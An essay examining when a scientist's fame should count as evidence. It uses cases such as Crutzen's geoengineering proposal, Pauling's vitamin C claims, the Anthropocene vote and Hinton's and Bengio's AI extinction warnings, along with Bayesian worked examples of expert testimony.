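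By 2003, distinguished figures had published all the main parts of the case. People probably ignored Turing and Wiener because their warnings seemed premature, not because the topic was stigmatized. *Science* published Wiener without apparent difficulty, and Samuel answered him politely enough. The machines of 1960 could play decent checkers, and it was reasonable to think the question could wait. A warning that seems premature needs better evidence of danger rather than a more famous speaker, and Hinton and Bengio could point to ChatGPT as evidence.

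### Famous scientists with weaker evidence

Irving Langmuir shows how a laureate can make a subject respectable for a while and then leave it worse off. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1932, and after the Second World War he promoted seeding clouds with particles such as silver iodide to make rain. He quickly won military support and claimed success in field experiments. According to Keith, private cloud seeders were targeting an area equal to 14 percent of the contiguous United States by 1951. In the early 1970s the government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification. But large trials never produced convincing results, and many academic meteorologists came to disdain the subject for its broken promises and its salesmen. To explain why people generally saw geoengineering as "fringe entertainment at best", Schmidt pointed to other grand schemes, such as a Soviet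 plan to melt the Arctic and a proposal to dam the Straits of Gibraltar, but the failure of cloud seeding probably contributed too.

Linus Pauling had won two Nobel Prizes, for chemistry and for peace, when he published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* in 1970. He recommended a gram or more of the vitamin a day, many times the usual allowance. An important part of his evidence was a Swiss trial of 279 skiers, in which those who took a gram a day caught fewer colds than those who took a placebo. Sales of vitamin C soared. Most doctors were skeptical, but researchers tested his claim. In 2013 Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker combined the trials in a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. Regular doses made almost no difference to how often ordinary people caught colds, though they shortened adults' colds by about 8 percent. Pauling had apparently generalized from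 one of the few groups the vitamin did protect, since it roughly halved the number of colds among people under short bouts of severe physical stress, including marathon runners, soldiers training in the cold and skiers.

Pauling's claim that vitamin C helped cancer patients fared worse. With the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron, he reported in 1976 that 100 dying patients given large doses had lived about four times as long as similar patients from hospital records. Two randomized trials at the Mayo Clinic then found no benefit from the vitamin in pill form. Pauling disputed them for the rest of his life. Some researchers have since returned to the question because Cameron had at first given the vitamin by injection, which produces much higher levels in the blood. Pauling's fame brought the subject a great deal of attention and several proper tests, which is more than most neglected ideas get,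 but it couldn't change the results.

Brian Josephson shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on superconductors he did as a 22-year-old student. In 2001 he wrote a note for a booklet accompanying a set of British stamps that honored the Nobel Prizes. In it he suggested that quantum theory, combined with theories of information, might lead to an explanation of telepathy. The physicist David Deutsch called this "utter rubbish".

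Telepathy had some experimental evidence in its favor. In one common design, a person tries to transmit a picture to someone in mild sensory isolation, who then has to pick it out from four. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Daryl Bem and Charles Honorton reported a success rate of 32 percent in 1994, but when Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 later studies in 1999, they found no significant effect. Physicists did not follow Josephson into the subject, and some of them extended its stigma to him. In 2010 the organizers of a physics conference withdrew his invitation because of his interest in the paranormal, though they later restored it.

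Fred Hoyle did as much as anyone to work out how stars make the chemical elements, though he never won a Nobel Prize, and his radio talks had made him a household name in Britain. In the late 1970s he and the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe argued that life had reached Earth from space, that much interstellar dust consisted of bacteria, and that comets still delivered diseases such as influenza. Their best evidence was that dust near the center of the galaxy absorbs infrared light much as dried bacteria do. But other mixtures of organic molecules do too, and biologists could already explain influenza by its observed spread from person to person.

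A milder version of the subject did become respectable. Scientists now study how comets and meteorites may have brought organic molecules to the early Earth, and whether microbes could survive a journey between planets inside a rock. NASA set up an astrobiology institute in 1998, two years after scientists reported possible fossils in a meteorite from Mars. New observations and NASA's money seem to have mattered more than Hoyle's name, and some researchers probably had to distinguish their ideas from his.

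### Comparing the cases

| Case | Standing | Closeness to the field | Reputation for impartiality | New content | Outside circumstances | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budyko, 1974 | Leading Soviet climate scientist | High | Uncertain in the West | High | Backlash against weather control; fears of cooling | Little in the West; revived in Russia |
| National Academy report, 1992 | High, but a committee's | High | Fairly good | Moderate: cost comparisons | New climate treaty | Little |
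| Teller and colleagues, 1997 | Very famous physicist | Low to moderate | Poor | Moderate: engineered particles | Negotiations over emission cuts | Little, apart from critics' tests |
| Crutzen, 2006 | Nobel laureate | High | Good | Low: link to clean air | Rising emissions | Strong among researchers |
| Turing, 1951 | High among mathematicians | High | Good | High | No capable machines | Almost none |
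| Wiener, 1960 | Very famous mathematician | Moderate | Good | High | First learning programs | A rebuttal; quoted decades later |
| Good, 1965 | Respected statistician | Moderate | Good | High | Optimism about AI | Mostly in science fiction at first |
| Joy, 2000 | Prominent computer engineer | Moderate | Good | Low | Internet boom | Wide press debate, little research |
| Rees, 2003 | Astronomer Royal | Low | Good | Low | Fear of terrorism | Polite interest; a center in 2012 |
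| Hawking, 2014 | World-famous physicist | Low | Good | Low | Faster progress in AI; Bostrom's book | Strong in headlines, weak among researchers |
| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | Turing Award winners | Very high | Good | Moderate: copying, shorter timescales | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Strong in press and politics |
| Langmuir, from 1946 | Nobel laureate | Moderate | Declined | High | Cold War money | Strong, then a collapse |
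| Pauling, 1970 | Two Nobel Prizes | Moderate | Declined | Moderate | Public interest in vitamins | Huge sales; trials mostly negative |
| Hoyle, late 1970s | Famous astronomer | Low in biology | Seen as a contrarian | Moderate | Discovery of molecules in space | None for his claim |
| Josephson, 2001 | Nobel laureate | Low | Poor on this topic | Low | None obvious | None |

Prestige was not enough. Wiener, Teller, Pauling, Josephson and Hoyle were all eminent when they spoke, but none of them made his subject respectable among scientists in the way he wanted. Closeness to the field was not enough either, as Turing, Budyko and the Academy panel found. Originality seems to have helped little, or even to have come at the wrong time, since the people who first had the ideas got less of a response than those who repeated them.

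Crutzen and the Academy panel make the most useful comparison. Both had relevant expertise, fairly good reputations and much the same proposal, but Crutzen spoke fourteen years later, so timing is a strong candidate for explaining his greater success. Trust and knowledge of the subject may also matter, since Crutzen and Teller differed in how far other scientists trusted them, and Hinton and Hawking in how well they knew the subject. Unfortunately, the more successful speaker in all three pairs also came later, when there was more reason to listen. Teller died in 2003, and nobody can say how scientists would have received him after a few more years of rising emissions.

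The first section lacked a case in which an eminent speaker publishes a weaker text, and the laureates with weak evidence come closest to it. They suggest that a famous scientist can win headlines, sales, money and even clinical trials for a poor argument, but that other scientists' respect doesn't last once the results are in. The comparison is loose, because telepathy and vitamin C differ from geoengineering in much more than the quality of the argument. The speakers also asked for different things. Crutzen wanted research, which scientists could support while doubting that the scheme would work. Pauling wanted people to take vitamin C, and a negative trial was enough to show that most of them didn't need to.

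The cases are also not independent of one another. Crutzen cited Budyko, the Academy report and Teller and colleagues, and Hawking's article borrowed from Good. Schneider sat on the 1992 panel and edited the journal that published Crutzen. The earlier speakers may have helped the later ones succeed. If so, it's misleading to count only the later ones as successes.

A more serious problem is that everyone who picks such cases knows how they turned out. People retell the stories of Pauling and Josephson because it is funny when a Nobel laureate believes something silly. Knowing the outcome also affects the ratings, because it is easy to call a speaker untrustworthy after the audience has stopped listening. Even the outcomes depend on when one looks. Someone filling in the table in 1994 could have read Stanford's press release and marked the Academy report as a success.

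Luis Alvarez does not fit the pattern. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1968 and had no training in paleontology. In 1980 he, his geologist son Walter, and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. Many paleontologists resisted, and Alvarez told the *New York Times* that they were more like stamp collectors than scientists. He was bad at winning their trust, yet sudden catastrophes from space became an ordinary scientific subject. He and his colleagues had found a layer of clay with far more iridium than expected, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and common in asteroids, and other people could measure it for themselves.

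The table has only fifteen rows and six columns, and hardly any two cases differ in only one respect, so it can suggest conditions but can't separate their effects. In a fairer test, someone who didn't know the outcomes would first list every laureate who publicly took up an unpopular subject over some period.

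## When a scientist's standing is good evidence

Believing a claim because of who makes it may sometimes be reasonable, though it can also mislead, as when people bought vitamin C because Linus Pauling recommended it. Textbooks on critical thinking have long discouraged this kind of trust. According to *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, traditional lists of fallacies include the appeal to authority, but writers in that tradition increasingly accept that some such appeals are reasonable. If they are right, Paul Crutzen's standing may have given climate scientists a reason to take geoengineering more seriously when he did.

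### Why nobody can check everything

The philosopher John Hardwig made the best-known case for relying on experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor. He could have looked into any one of them, but not all, and he doubted he had the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for some, such as relativity. He argued that a person can still have good reason to believe these things if they have good reason to think somebody else does. He thought that someone who insists on judging everything alone ends up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it is sometimes more rational not to think for oneself.

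Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Crutzen likewise relied on James Hansen's calculation of the cooling effect of Pinatubo's sulfur.

Hardwig allowed exceptions. A layman may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. These personal objections matter more to a layman than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument without considering the motives behind it. The last exception is important for stigmatized topics, because if colleagues penalize experts for taking a danger seriously, the experts' silence is weak evidence that the danger isn't there.

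He also made the stranger claim that an expert's opinion is evidence only that the expert knows the subject, not that the opinion is true. He reasoned that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layman learns that an expert has made it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but agrees that experts depend on one another. Almassi seems right to reject it, because a patient who hears a diagnosis gains evidence even though the world's total stock of evidence stays the same.

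### How far one speaker should move a listener

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives a way to measure what the patient has gained. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, applied it to arguments from more and less reliable people. Let H be a claim and S the event that a certain person asserts it. In terms of odds, the theorem is:

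P(H | S) / P(not H | S) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)]

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the person speaks, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the chance that the person would speak if the claim were true divided by the chance they would if it were false.

Suppose a listener gives some danger a 5 percent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. A scientist then warns about it, and would be four times as likely to do so if the danger were real as if it weren't. The odds become 4 to 19, which is about 17 percent. A second warning with the same ratio, from a scientist who has looked into the matter independently, raises the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46 percent.

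These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ratio for a particular scientist. But under the formula, fame matters only if it goes with a high ratio. A celebrity who would give the same warning whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, so the warning is not evidence. An obscure specialist who would speak up only after finding something wrong has a high ratio. So does someone who loses by speaking, since they are unlikely to do so without a good reason.

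Hahn and colleagues then separated the argument from the reliability of the person giving it. To see what follows, suppose that an unreliable speaker gives an argument half the time whether or not the claim is true, so that hearing it is uninformative. A reliable speaker gives a strong argument 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 10 percent if it is false. For a weak argument, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. If the listener thinks the speaker is 90 percent likely to be reliable, the likelihood ratio for the strong argument is

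(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.77 / 0.14 = 5.5

A listener who began at 5 percent should end up with these beliefs:

| | Speaker 90% likely to be reliable | Speaker 30% likely to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 22% | 8% |
| Weak argument | 7% | 6% |

Trust in the source makes a large difference to how convincing a strong argument is, but hardly any to a weak one. Hahn and colleagues found this kind of interaction in two experiments on how people judge arguments. So even if all of Crutzen's readers had been perfectly rational, it would be hard to separate the influence of his name from that of his text.

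Listeners should also revise their opinion of the speaker. With the same numbers, if someone gives the strong argument for a claim that seems 95 percent likely to be false, the chance that they are reliable drops from 90 percent to about 71 percent, or from 30 percent to about 10 percent. Some of the damage to reputation on a stigmatized topic may therefore be a reasonable response to an improbable claim. A laureate can withstand the loss better than an unknown researcher can, which is roughly what Edwin Hollander's theory of credit predicts for other reasons. But stigma must have other causes too, because some of the colleagues who opposed Crutzen's essay feared its effects on climate policy, a concern unrelated to his reliability.

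### Followers and long lists of names

A second speaker adds evidence only if that person might have disagreed with the first. The philosopher Alvin Goldman showed this with the example of a guru and his followers. According to Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, when X and Y both assert H, the combined likelihood ratio is:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence and the listener in the example stays at 17 percent. The same is true if Y goes along with X only 80 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, because the fraction is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is also 1.

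Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose Y would agree 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 40 percent if it weren't. The second fraction is then 2, and the listener's belief rises to about 30 percent. Goldman described two ways Y's agreement could depend on whether X is right. Y might reach the same conclusion separately, for instance through a different experiment, or might check X's reasons for flaws that X had missed and find none that hold up.

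A long list of signatures can carry little information because the signers don't decide independently. Suppose 1,000 people sign a warning, and each is only 1 percent more likely to sign if the danger is real. Treating their signatures as independent would raise a 5 percent belief in the danger to 99.9 percent, which is absurd. People who sign an open letter have usually read the same text and seen the same news, and some sign because of the names already on it. The organizers choose whom to approach, and the list leaves out everyone who declined. Some people also sign without believing much of what the letter says, as the 2023 pause letter showed.

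The 99 people named on Hardwig's physics paper contributed different parts of the work, which not all of their colleagues could check, whereas the signatories of an open letter endorse the same few sentences. Ten people who had each run their own tests of an AI system could provide more evidence than 10,000 who had only read about one. Dawn Song's signature on the 2026 employees' letter was more informative than most because she cited her own evaluations.

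People seem to take independence into account, though perhaps not enough. In the experiment in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, participants found an independent consensus more convincing than a dependent one, but the difference was quite small.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence for a novice who has to choose between two experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's;
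- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

None of these is easy to use. A novice usually can't judge the technical steps in an argument, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Even then, a quick and polished reply may only show practice at debating. On interests, Goldman cited a study of cancer-drug research in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot, because the experts will all agree. He mentioned researchers who exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders to attract funding.

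He thought track records might be the best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone can check on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether a novice can get from doubt to a well-justified judgment by assessing experts this way. That pessimism seems reasonable for human extinction, since nobody can have a record of predicting it correctly.

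Experts are novices outside their own fields. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls them trespassers when they judge a subject without the evidence or the skills to interpret it. Pauling is his first example. Experts can also trespass without noticing, because many questions that seem to belong to one field require evidence from several. Ballantyne calls these *hybridized questions*. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which the physicist Luis Alvarez investigated.

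A trespasser might claim that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that the evidence from his own field is conclusive, or that his skills carry over. Ballantyne expects the last claim to be among the most common, but doubts that trespassers can often justify it. Psychologists have found that skills transfer most easily between similar problems. In one study, professional historians interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high school students did, but specialists in American history did better than the other historians. In another, experimenters told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, applying a skill that worked in arithmetic class to a question it couldn't answer.

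Trespassers also tend to be unaware of how little they know about the other field. Ballantyne recommends that they learn it, confine themselves to narrower questions, or work with someone from that field who can test their answers. Working with a geologist and two chemists probably helped Alvarez's theory more than his Nobel Prize did.

### Testing the three cases

Crutzen does well on most of these tests when the subject is the stratosphere. He had won his Nobel Prize for work on ozone, he had no obvious stake in the scheme, and his essay appeared next to replies from people competent to criticize it. He does less well on how long the injections would have to continue, where Michael MacCracken and Raymond Pierrehumbert had the better argument.

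Crutzen was also making claims about politics. His pessimism about emission cuts has proved correct so far, but predicting this took no chemistry, and one correct guess is a short track record. He also had no special qualifications to judge whether research on reflecting sunlight would make governments less willing to cut emissions. Whether such research should go ahead is therefore both a scientific and a political question, and he was an expert on only part of it.

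Stephen Hawking had no evidence of his own about machine learning, so someone who already knew Irving Good's argument about self-improving machines should have learned almost nothing from hearing that Hawking accepted it. But the newspaper article he wrote with three colleagues in May 2014 had two advantages over his better-known remark to the BBC that December. It claimed that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a brain, which physicists are well placed to judge. And one of the co-authors was an AI researcher, Stuart Russell, which is the kind of collaboration that Ballantyne recommends.

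Geoffrey Hinton's or Yoshua Bengio's testimony on how neural networks learn is about as good as expert testimony gets. They developed some of the basic methods, and today's chatbots show that their approach worked. By their own account, they were worse at judging the pace of progress. They changed their minds in 2023, when the evidence changed, which counts in their favor, but they could still overestimate or underestimate the pace in the future.

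In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi is skeptical of experts in general, citing evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that they have much the same biases. This is a good reason to be careful with anyone's predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive, though not to doubt Hinton on backpropagation, which he has tested for decades.

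Much of Bengio's case about the risk of catastrophe lies outside his field. Of the four probabilities in his formula for that risk, only A, the chance that people will soon know how to build superhuman AI cheaply, is mostly about machine learning. B and C depend wholly or partly on how malicious or careless people will be, and D, the chance that existing defenses will hold, depends on security, medicine and government.

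A listener who gives A, B and C 10 percent each and D 90 percent puts the risk at about 0.2 percent. If the listener defers to Bengio on A alone and raises it to 50 percent, the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.1, or about 1 percent, which is five times higher. Someone who puts all four at 50 percent gets a risk of 19 percent, but to reach that figure the listener would also have to change their beliefs about human behavior, and a Turing Award doesn't make anyone an authority on that. The same problem applies to people who dismiss the risk. An economist who is sure that companies will keep AI under control is speaking outside their expertise if this depends on a guess about what the systems will be able to do.

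*Who Speaks for Science?* sets a stricter standard for scientists' public claims. To be credible, a claim should reflect a consensus of people with the relevant expertise, in a community diverse enough to correct its members' biases. None of these warnings met that standard when they were first given. The standard is good for deciding what to treat as established, and it would have protected people from Pauling's claims. But people who used it to decide whom to listen to would ignore the first expert to notice a danger.

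### When equally qualified experts disagree

Yann LeCun, whose credentials matched Hinton's and Bengio's, rejected their warnings. In the Bayesian example, if he is as reliable as each of them, his dissent has a likelihood ratio of one quarter. If Hinton's and Bengio's judgments were independent, they would raise a 5 percent belief to 46 percent, and LeCun's dissent would lower it to 17 percent. If their judgments were partly dependent, as in the calculation that gave 30 percent, his dissent would lower it to about 10 percent. A two-to-one majority among laureates therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

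Goldman pointed out that a small group of experts may outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists just because the creationists outnumbered them.

Hardwig thought that a layman faced with divided experts should suspend belief or, if that isn't possible, admit that he has no rational basis for choosing. A layman's casual inquiry can't settle what the experts' long one has not. But he shouldn't conclude from their disagreement that there is no danger. If the opinions of equally reliable experts cancel each other out, a listener who started with a 5 percent estimate of the chance of extinction still has that estimate, which would be more than enough to justify precautions.

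If people who understand neural networks equally well reach opposite conclusions about extinction risk, understanding neural networks probably isn't enough to settle the question. Tests of how actual systems pursue their goals would be more useful than another laureate's opinion.

### Reasons to investigate and reasons to believe

According to Ballantyne, it can be appropriate to investigate a question outside one's field, but usually not to hold a confident opinion about it. The same distinction applies to people deciding how to respond to a famous scientist, because it takes much less evidence to justify an inquiry than a belief.

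Suppose a research project costs 1 unit and would be worth 20 if a danger turned out to be real. It is worth funding if the chance of the danger is above 5 percent, so a funder who puts the chance at 2 percent should turn it down. Suppose a scientist then warns about the danger, and this warning is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 4). The funder's estimate should rise to about 8 percent, which makes the project worth funding even though the danger is still unlikely to be real.

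Crutzen asked for little more than this. In 2006 Gavin Schmidt applied a low standard to research and a higher one to the scheme itself, so he could consistently think that Crutzen's involvement made the idea legitimate and doubt that anyone could make it work. The finance reviewers who found a subject more worth investigating when they saw Vernon Smith's name may also have been partly justified, since a laureate who works on a problem has presumably judged it worth the time.

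A laureate's example can give researchers permission to work on a topic they already thought important, even if the laureate's support is no evidence for the claim (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). So a field's growth after an eminent scientist speaks is not evidence that more people believe the claim. But the field's results are no less sound because a famous scientist helped to start it.

Ballantyne finds it unclear how Pauling's ventures into medicine could have made the world better off. By his own distinction, this seems a little harsh. The word of a chemist with two Nobel Prizes was a fair reason to run trials of vitamin C, though not a good reason for people to start taking a gram a day before the results were in. The trials did find a benefit for people under severe physical stress.

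The lower standard for research also assumes that research does little harm. David Keith feared for years that this wasn't true of geoengineering. Crutzen couldn't use his expertise in atmospheric chemistry to show that this fear was mistaken, so his standing supported starting the research less strongly than it supported his claims about the stratosphere.

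## What is lost when standing replaces evidence

A funder who pays for research because a laureate recommends it expects the results to eventually replace the recommendation. Until then, people may treat the recommendation as a finding, and specialists may reach a different conclusion when they finally examine the question. Paul Crutzen started a dispute of this kind among geologists six years before his essay on sulfur.

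### The epoch that geologists voted down

At a meeting in Mexico in 2000, Crutzen lost patience with colleagues who kept calling the present epoch the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age. He said humans had changed the planet so much that this was now the Anthropocene. Fahy recounts that the biologist Eugene Stoermer had introduced the term independently in the 1980s. The two men wrote a two-page article for a research program's newsletter, and in 2002 Crutzen made the case alone in a one-page essay in *Nature*. He dated the new epoch from the late eighteenth century, when, according to measurements of air trapped in polar ice, greenhouse gas levels began to rise. By the end of 2020, more than 5,000 peer-reviewed articles had taken up the idea.

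Geologists add to the official timescale through a slow procedure. Specialists look for a place where rock layers record a boundary especially well and where geologists can match those layers to others elsewhere. A working group then writes a proposal, which three higher bodies must approve in turn. A "golden spike" usually marks the chosen layer.

Stanley Finney and Lucy Edwards objected in *The “Anthropocene” epoch* (2016) that every other unit on the geologic timescale came from the study of strata, whereas the Anthropocene "arose with Paul Crutzen", whom they identified as a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Finney chaired the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), which keeps the timescale, and Edwards worked at the US Geological Survey.

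Fahy reads this as a complaint that the idea owed its status to a laureate who was not a geologist. Finney and Edwards may have thought so, but they mention the prize only once and spend most of the article on geology. In published cores, the chemical traces of human activity took up a few tens of centimeters at most. Much of the other evidence consisted of predictions about what future geologists would find. The working group had by then proposed 1945 as the starting date, which made the epoch one human lifetime long and left out much of the farming, forest clearing and coal burning that had prompted the idea. Finney and Edwards thought "Anthropocene" was more like "Renaissance", a useful term that doesn't need an official start date.

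They also reported that when geologists explained all this, supporters often answered that official recognition was needed anyway, to make the public and governments aware of the human impact. A government told that geologists have recognized a new epoch will assume that they found it in the rocks. If geologists recognized the epoch to get the government's attention, they would be using their credibility to support a claim they had not established.

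Members of the working group replied that Crutzen had supplied a hypothesis, which they were testing against strata in the usual way. Recent sediments contain plastics, fly ash and radioactive fallout, and would be just as distinctive if a meteorite had caused the change. This seems a good answer to the complaint about the idea's origins, since a chemist's guess can be as right as a geologist's. In their response, Finney and Edwards (2016) agreed that the question could be studied scientifically despite its political consequences.

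The working group began in 2009 and submitted its formal proposal in October 2023. The epoch would now start around 1950, with a reference site at Crawford Lake in Ontario, where the evidence lay in 15 centimeters of mud. The ICS subcommission for the most recent part of Earth's history voted on the proposal in February and March 2024. *The Anthropocene*, an account from the International Union of Geological Sciences, gives the result as 4 in favor, 12 against and 3 abstentions. Critics had argued that people began altering the planet long before 1950, that they did so at different times in different places, and that an epoch shorter than a lifetime looks odd beside units that span thousands or millions of years. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, like the rise of oxygen in the ancient atmosphere, which needs no formal boundary.

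The losing side disputed the process. Jan Zalasiewicz, who had first led the working group, objected that the discussion was too short and omitted relevant information. The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* reports that the group also complained of a lack of scientific counterarguments. The union is hardly a neutral source, because Finney had become its secretary general. But the chairs of the ICS subcommissions upheld the vote 15 to 0, with one abstention and one chair standing aside, and Eos reports that the union declared in late March that the matter was settled.

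Crutzen's name may have helped spread the word "Anthropocene" to thousands of articles, but it was not enough to win approval from the small group of specialists who judged the proposed epoch against a definition. People who had taken the epoch for an established geological fact were mistaken, some of them for twenty years. Scholars who use the word to mean the human impact on the planet lose nothing, and IUGS and ICS expect them to keep using it. The working group also produced a large body of data on that impact, which IUGS praises in its account.

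### Hesitating to criticize a laureate

The British columnist George Monbiot read Crutzen's sulfur essay when it came out in August 2006 and thought he had found a serious omission. In *No Quick Fix*, Monbiot (2006) told *Guardian* readers that challenging a Nobel laureate on science is "not something you do lightly", and that he had hesitated, backed off and reread the paper. He published on August 29, so his hesitation delayed his criticism by a few weeks at most.

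Monbiot was one of the few readers to explain Crutzen's neglected point about air pollution, and his objection also concerned air pollution. In the 1970s and 1980s, droughts killed huge numbers of people in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where rainfall had dropped by 40 percent. Several studies had linked the drought to sulfur from European and North American chimneys. Sulfate particles made clouds brighter, which cooled the sea in the Northern Hemisphere and shifted the tropical rain belt south, away from the Sahel. American sulfur emissions fell by 39 percent between 1970 and 1996, and the rains returned in the 1990s. Monbiot did not claim to know whether sulfur in the stratosphere would also cause drought, but he was "staggered" that nobody seemed to be asking.

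He overstated his case in two places. He wrote that neither Crutzen nor, as far as he could find, any critic had mentioned this kind of damage, but *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* does note, in a clause that is easy to miss, that sulfate pollution affects "regional precipitation patterns". He also wrote of the famine victims that "we killed those people". *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall* (Haywood, Jones and colleagues, 2013) put the death toll at up to 250,000 but listed natural variability and overgrazing, along with industrial sulfur, as proposed causes.

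But he was right that someone should ask. Haywood and colleagues simulated stratospheric injections into one hemisphere at a time. Their conference abstract, *The impacts of Unilateral Stratospheric Geoengineering* (2013), reports that injections in the north caused a severe and prolonged Sahel drought, while injections in the south made the Sahel greener and more than doubled the productivity of its vegetation. With injections in both hemispheres, the monsoon stayed roughly where it was, according to *Stratospheric aerosols and their impact on Sahelian rainfall* (2013), a summary of the research.

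Monbiot's objection therefore holds against a one-sided scheme but is much weaker against a balanced one. Crutzen had suggested releasing the sulfur in the tropics, and Monbiot had wondered whether it would spread evenly from there. Even a balanced scheme would leave some regions better off than others. Ten years after Crutzen's essay, Alan Robock reused its main title for a comment, *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections: More Research Needed*. He wrote that volcanoes, which people had cited as harmless examples of cooling, were also an argument against the idea because of their effects on ozone and regional rainfall.

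Monbiot thought scientists had forgotten the drought because it happened in Africa, and he didn't blame the omission on Crutzen's fame. But the prize may have made such forgetting more harmful by starting the debate among the people a European laureate and an American journal editor were likely to consult.

We can't tell from this case how often critics hold back, because those who talk themselves out of an objection don't publish it. Monbiot had a national newspaper column and a book on climate change due the following month, and he overcame his doubts. A graduate student in Niger who noticed the same thing would have had more reason to assume that Crutzen had already thought of it. But several well-placed scientists attacked Crutzen's proposal at once. Fame attracts critics as well as intimidating them, and Monbiot probably would not have read the essay twice if an unknown chemist had written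 it.

### Hinton's numbers

In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. Newspapers around the world repeated the figure. He had explained it that June in a question session with METR, an organization that tests AI systems. His own estimate was above 50 percent, but he knew people who thought the danger much smaller, and 10 to 20 percent seemed plausible once he took everyone's opinion into account.

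Scientists are sensible to give weight to colleagues who disagree, but doing so makes their published estimates hard to use. Suppose Hinton privately thinks 50 percent, a colleague thinks 1 percent, and Hinton announces 15 percent as a compromise. A journalist who averages the two public figures gets 8 percent, while the average of the two private opinions is about 26 percent. The journalist has unknowingly counted the colleague's doubts twice. If the colleague had also adjusted toward Hinton, outsiders could not work out what either of them believed.

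The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers count past accidents, astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of craters, and forecasters rely on judgment. Only judgment is available for AI extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate a probability.

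People can test a forecaster's judgment by scoring many predictions, but this works badly for rare events. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to events whose real chance is one in a million will look almost perfect for years. Experts also disagree too much for any one estimate to represent expert opinion. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and hardly changed their estimates.

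This is a convincing criticism of the number but a weaker reason to relax, because even the superforecasters' figure, multiplied by eight billion people, gives about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that kind of calculation, since multiplying a guess by an enormous stake can justify almost any policy. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess, usually an unpublished one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk. Many people who fear extinction could accept that, though they would argue about whether the measures went far enough.

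Nobody can test Hinton's extinction estimate yet, but one of his earlier forecasts is easy to check. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals ignored Hinton and kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

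Hinton was more accurate about neural networks' ability to read medical images than about hospitals' need for radiologists. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the standard method and cut the number of readings by 44 percent. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, perform procedures and talk to patients and other doctors. Hospitals need somebody to take legal responsibility, and faster scanning leads doctors to order more scans. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, patients would now be waiting longer for their results.

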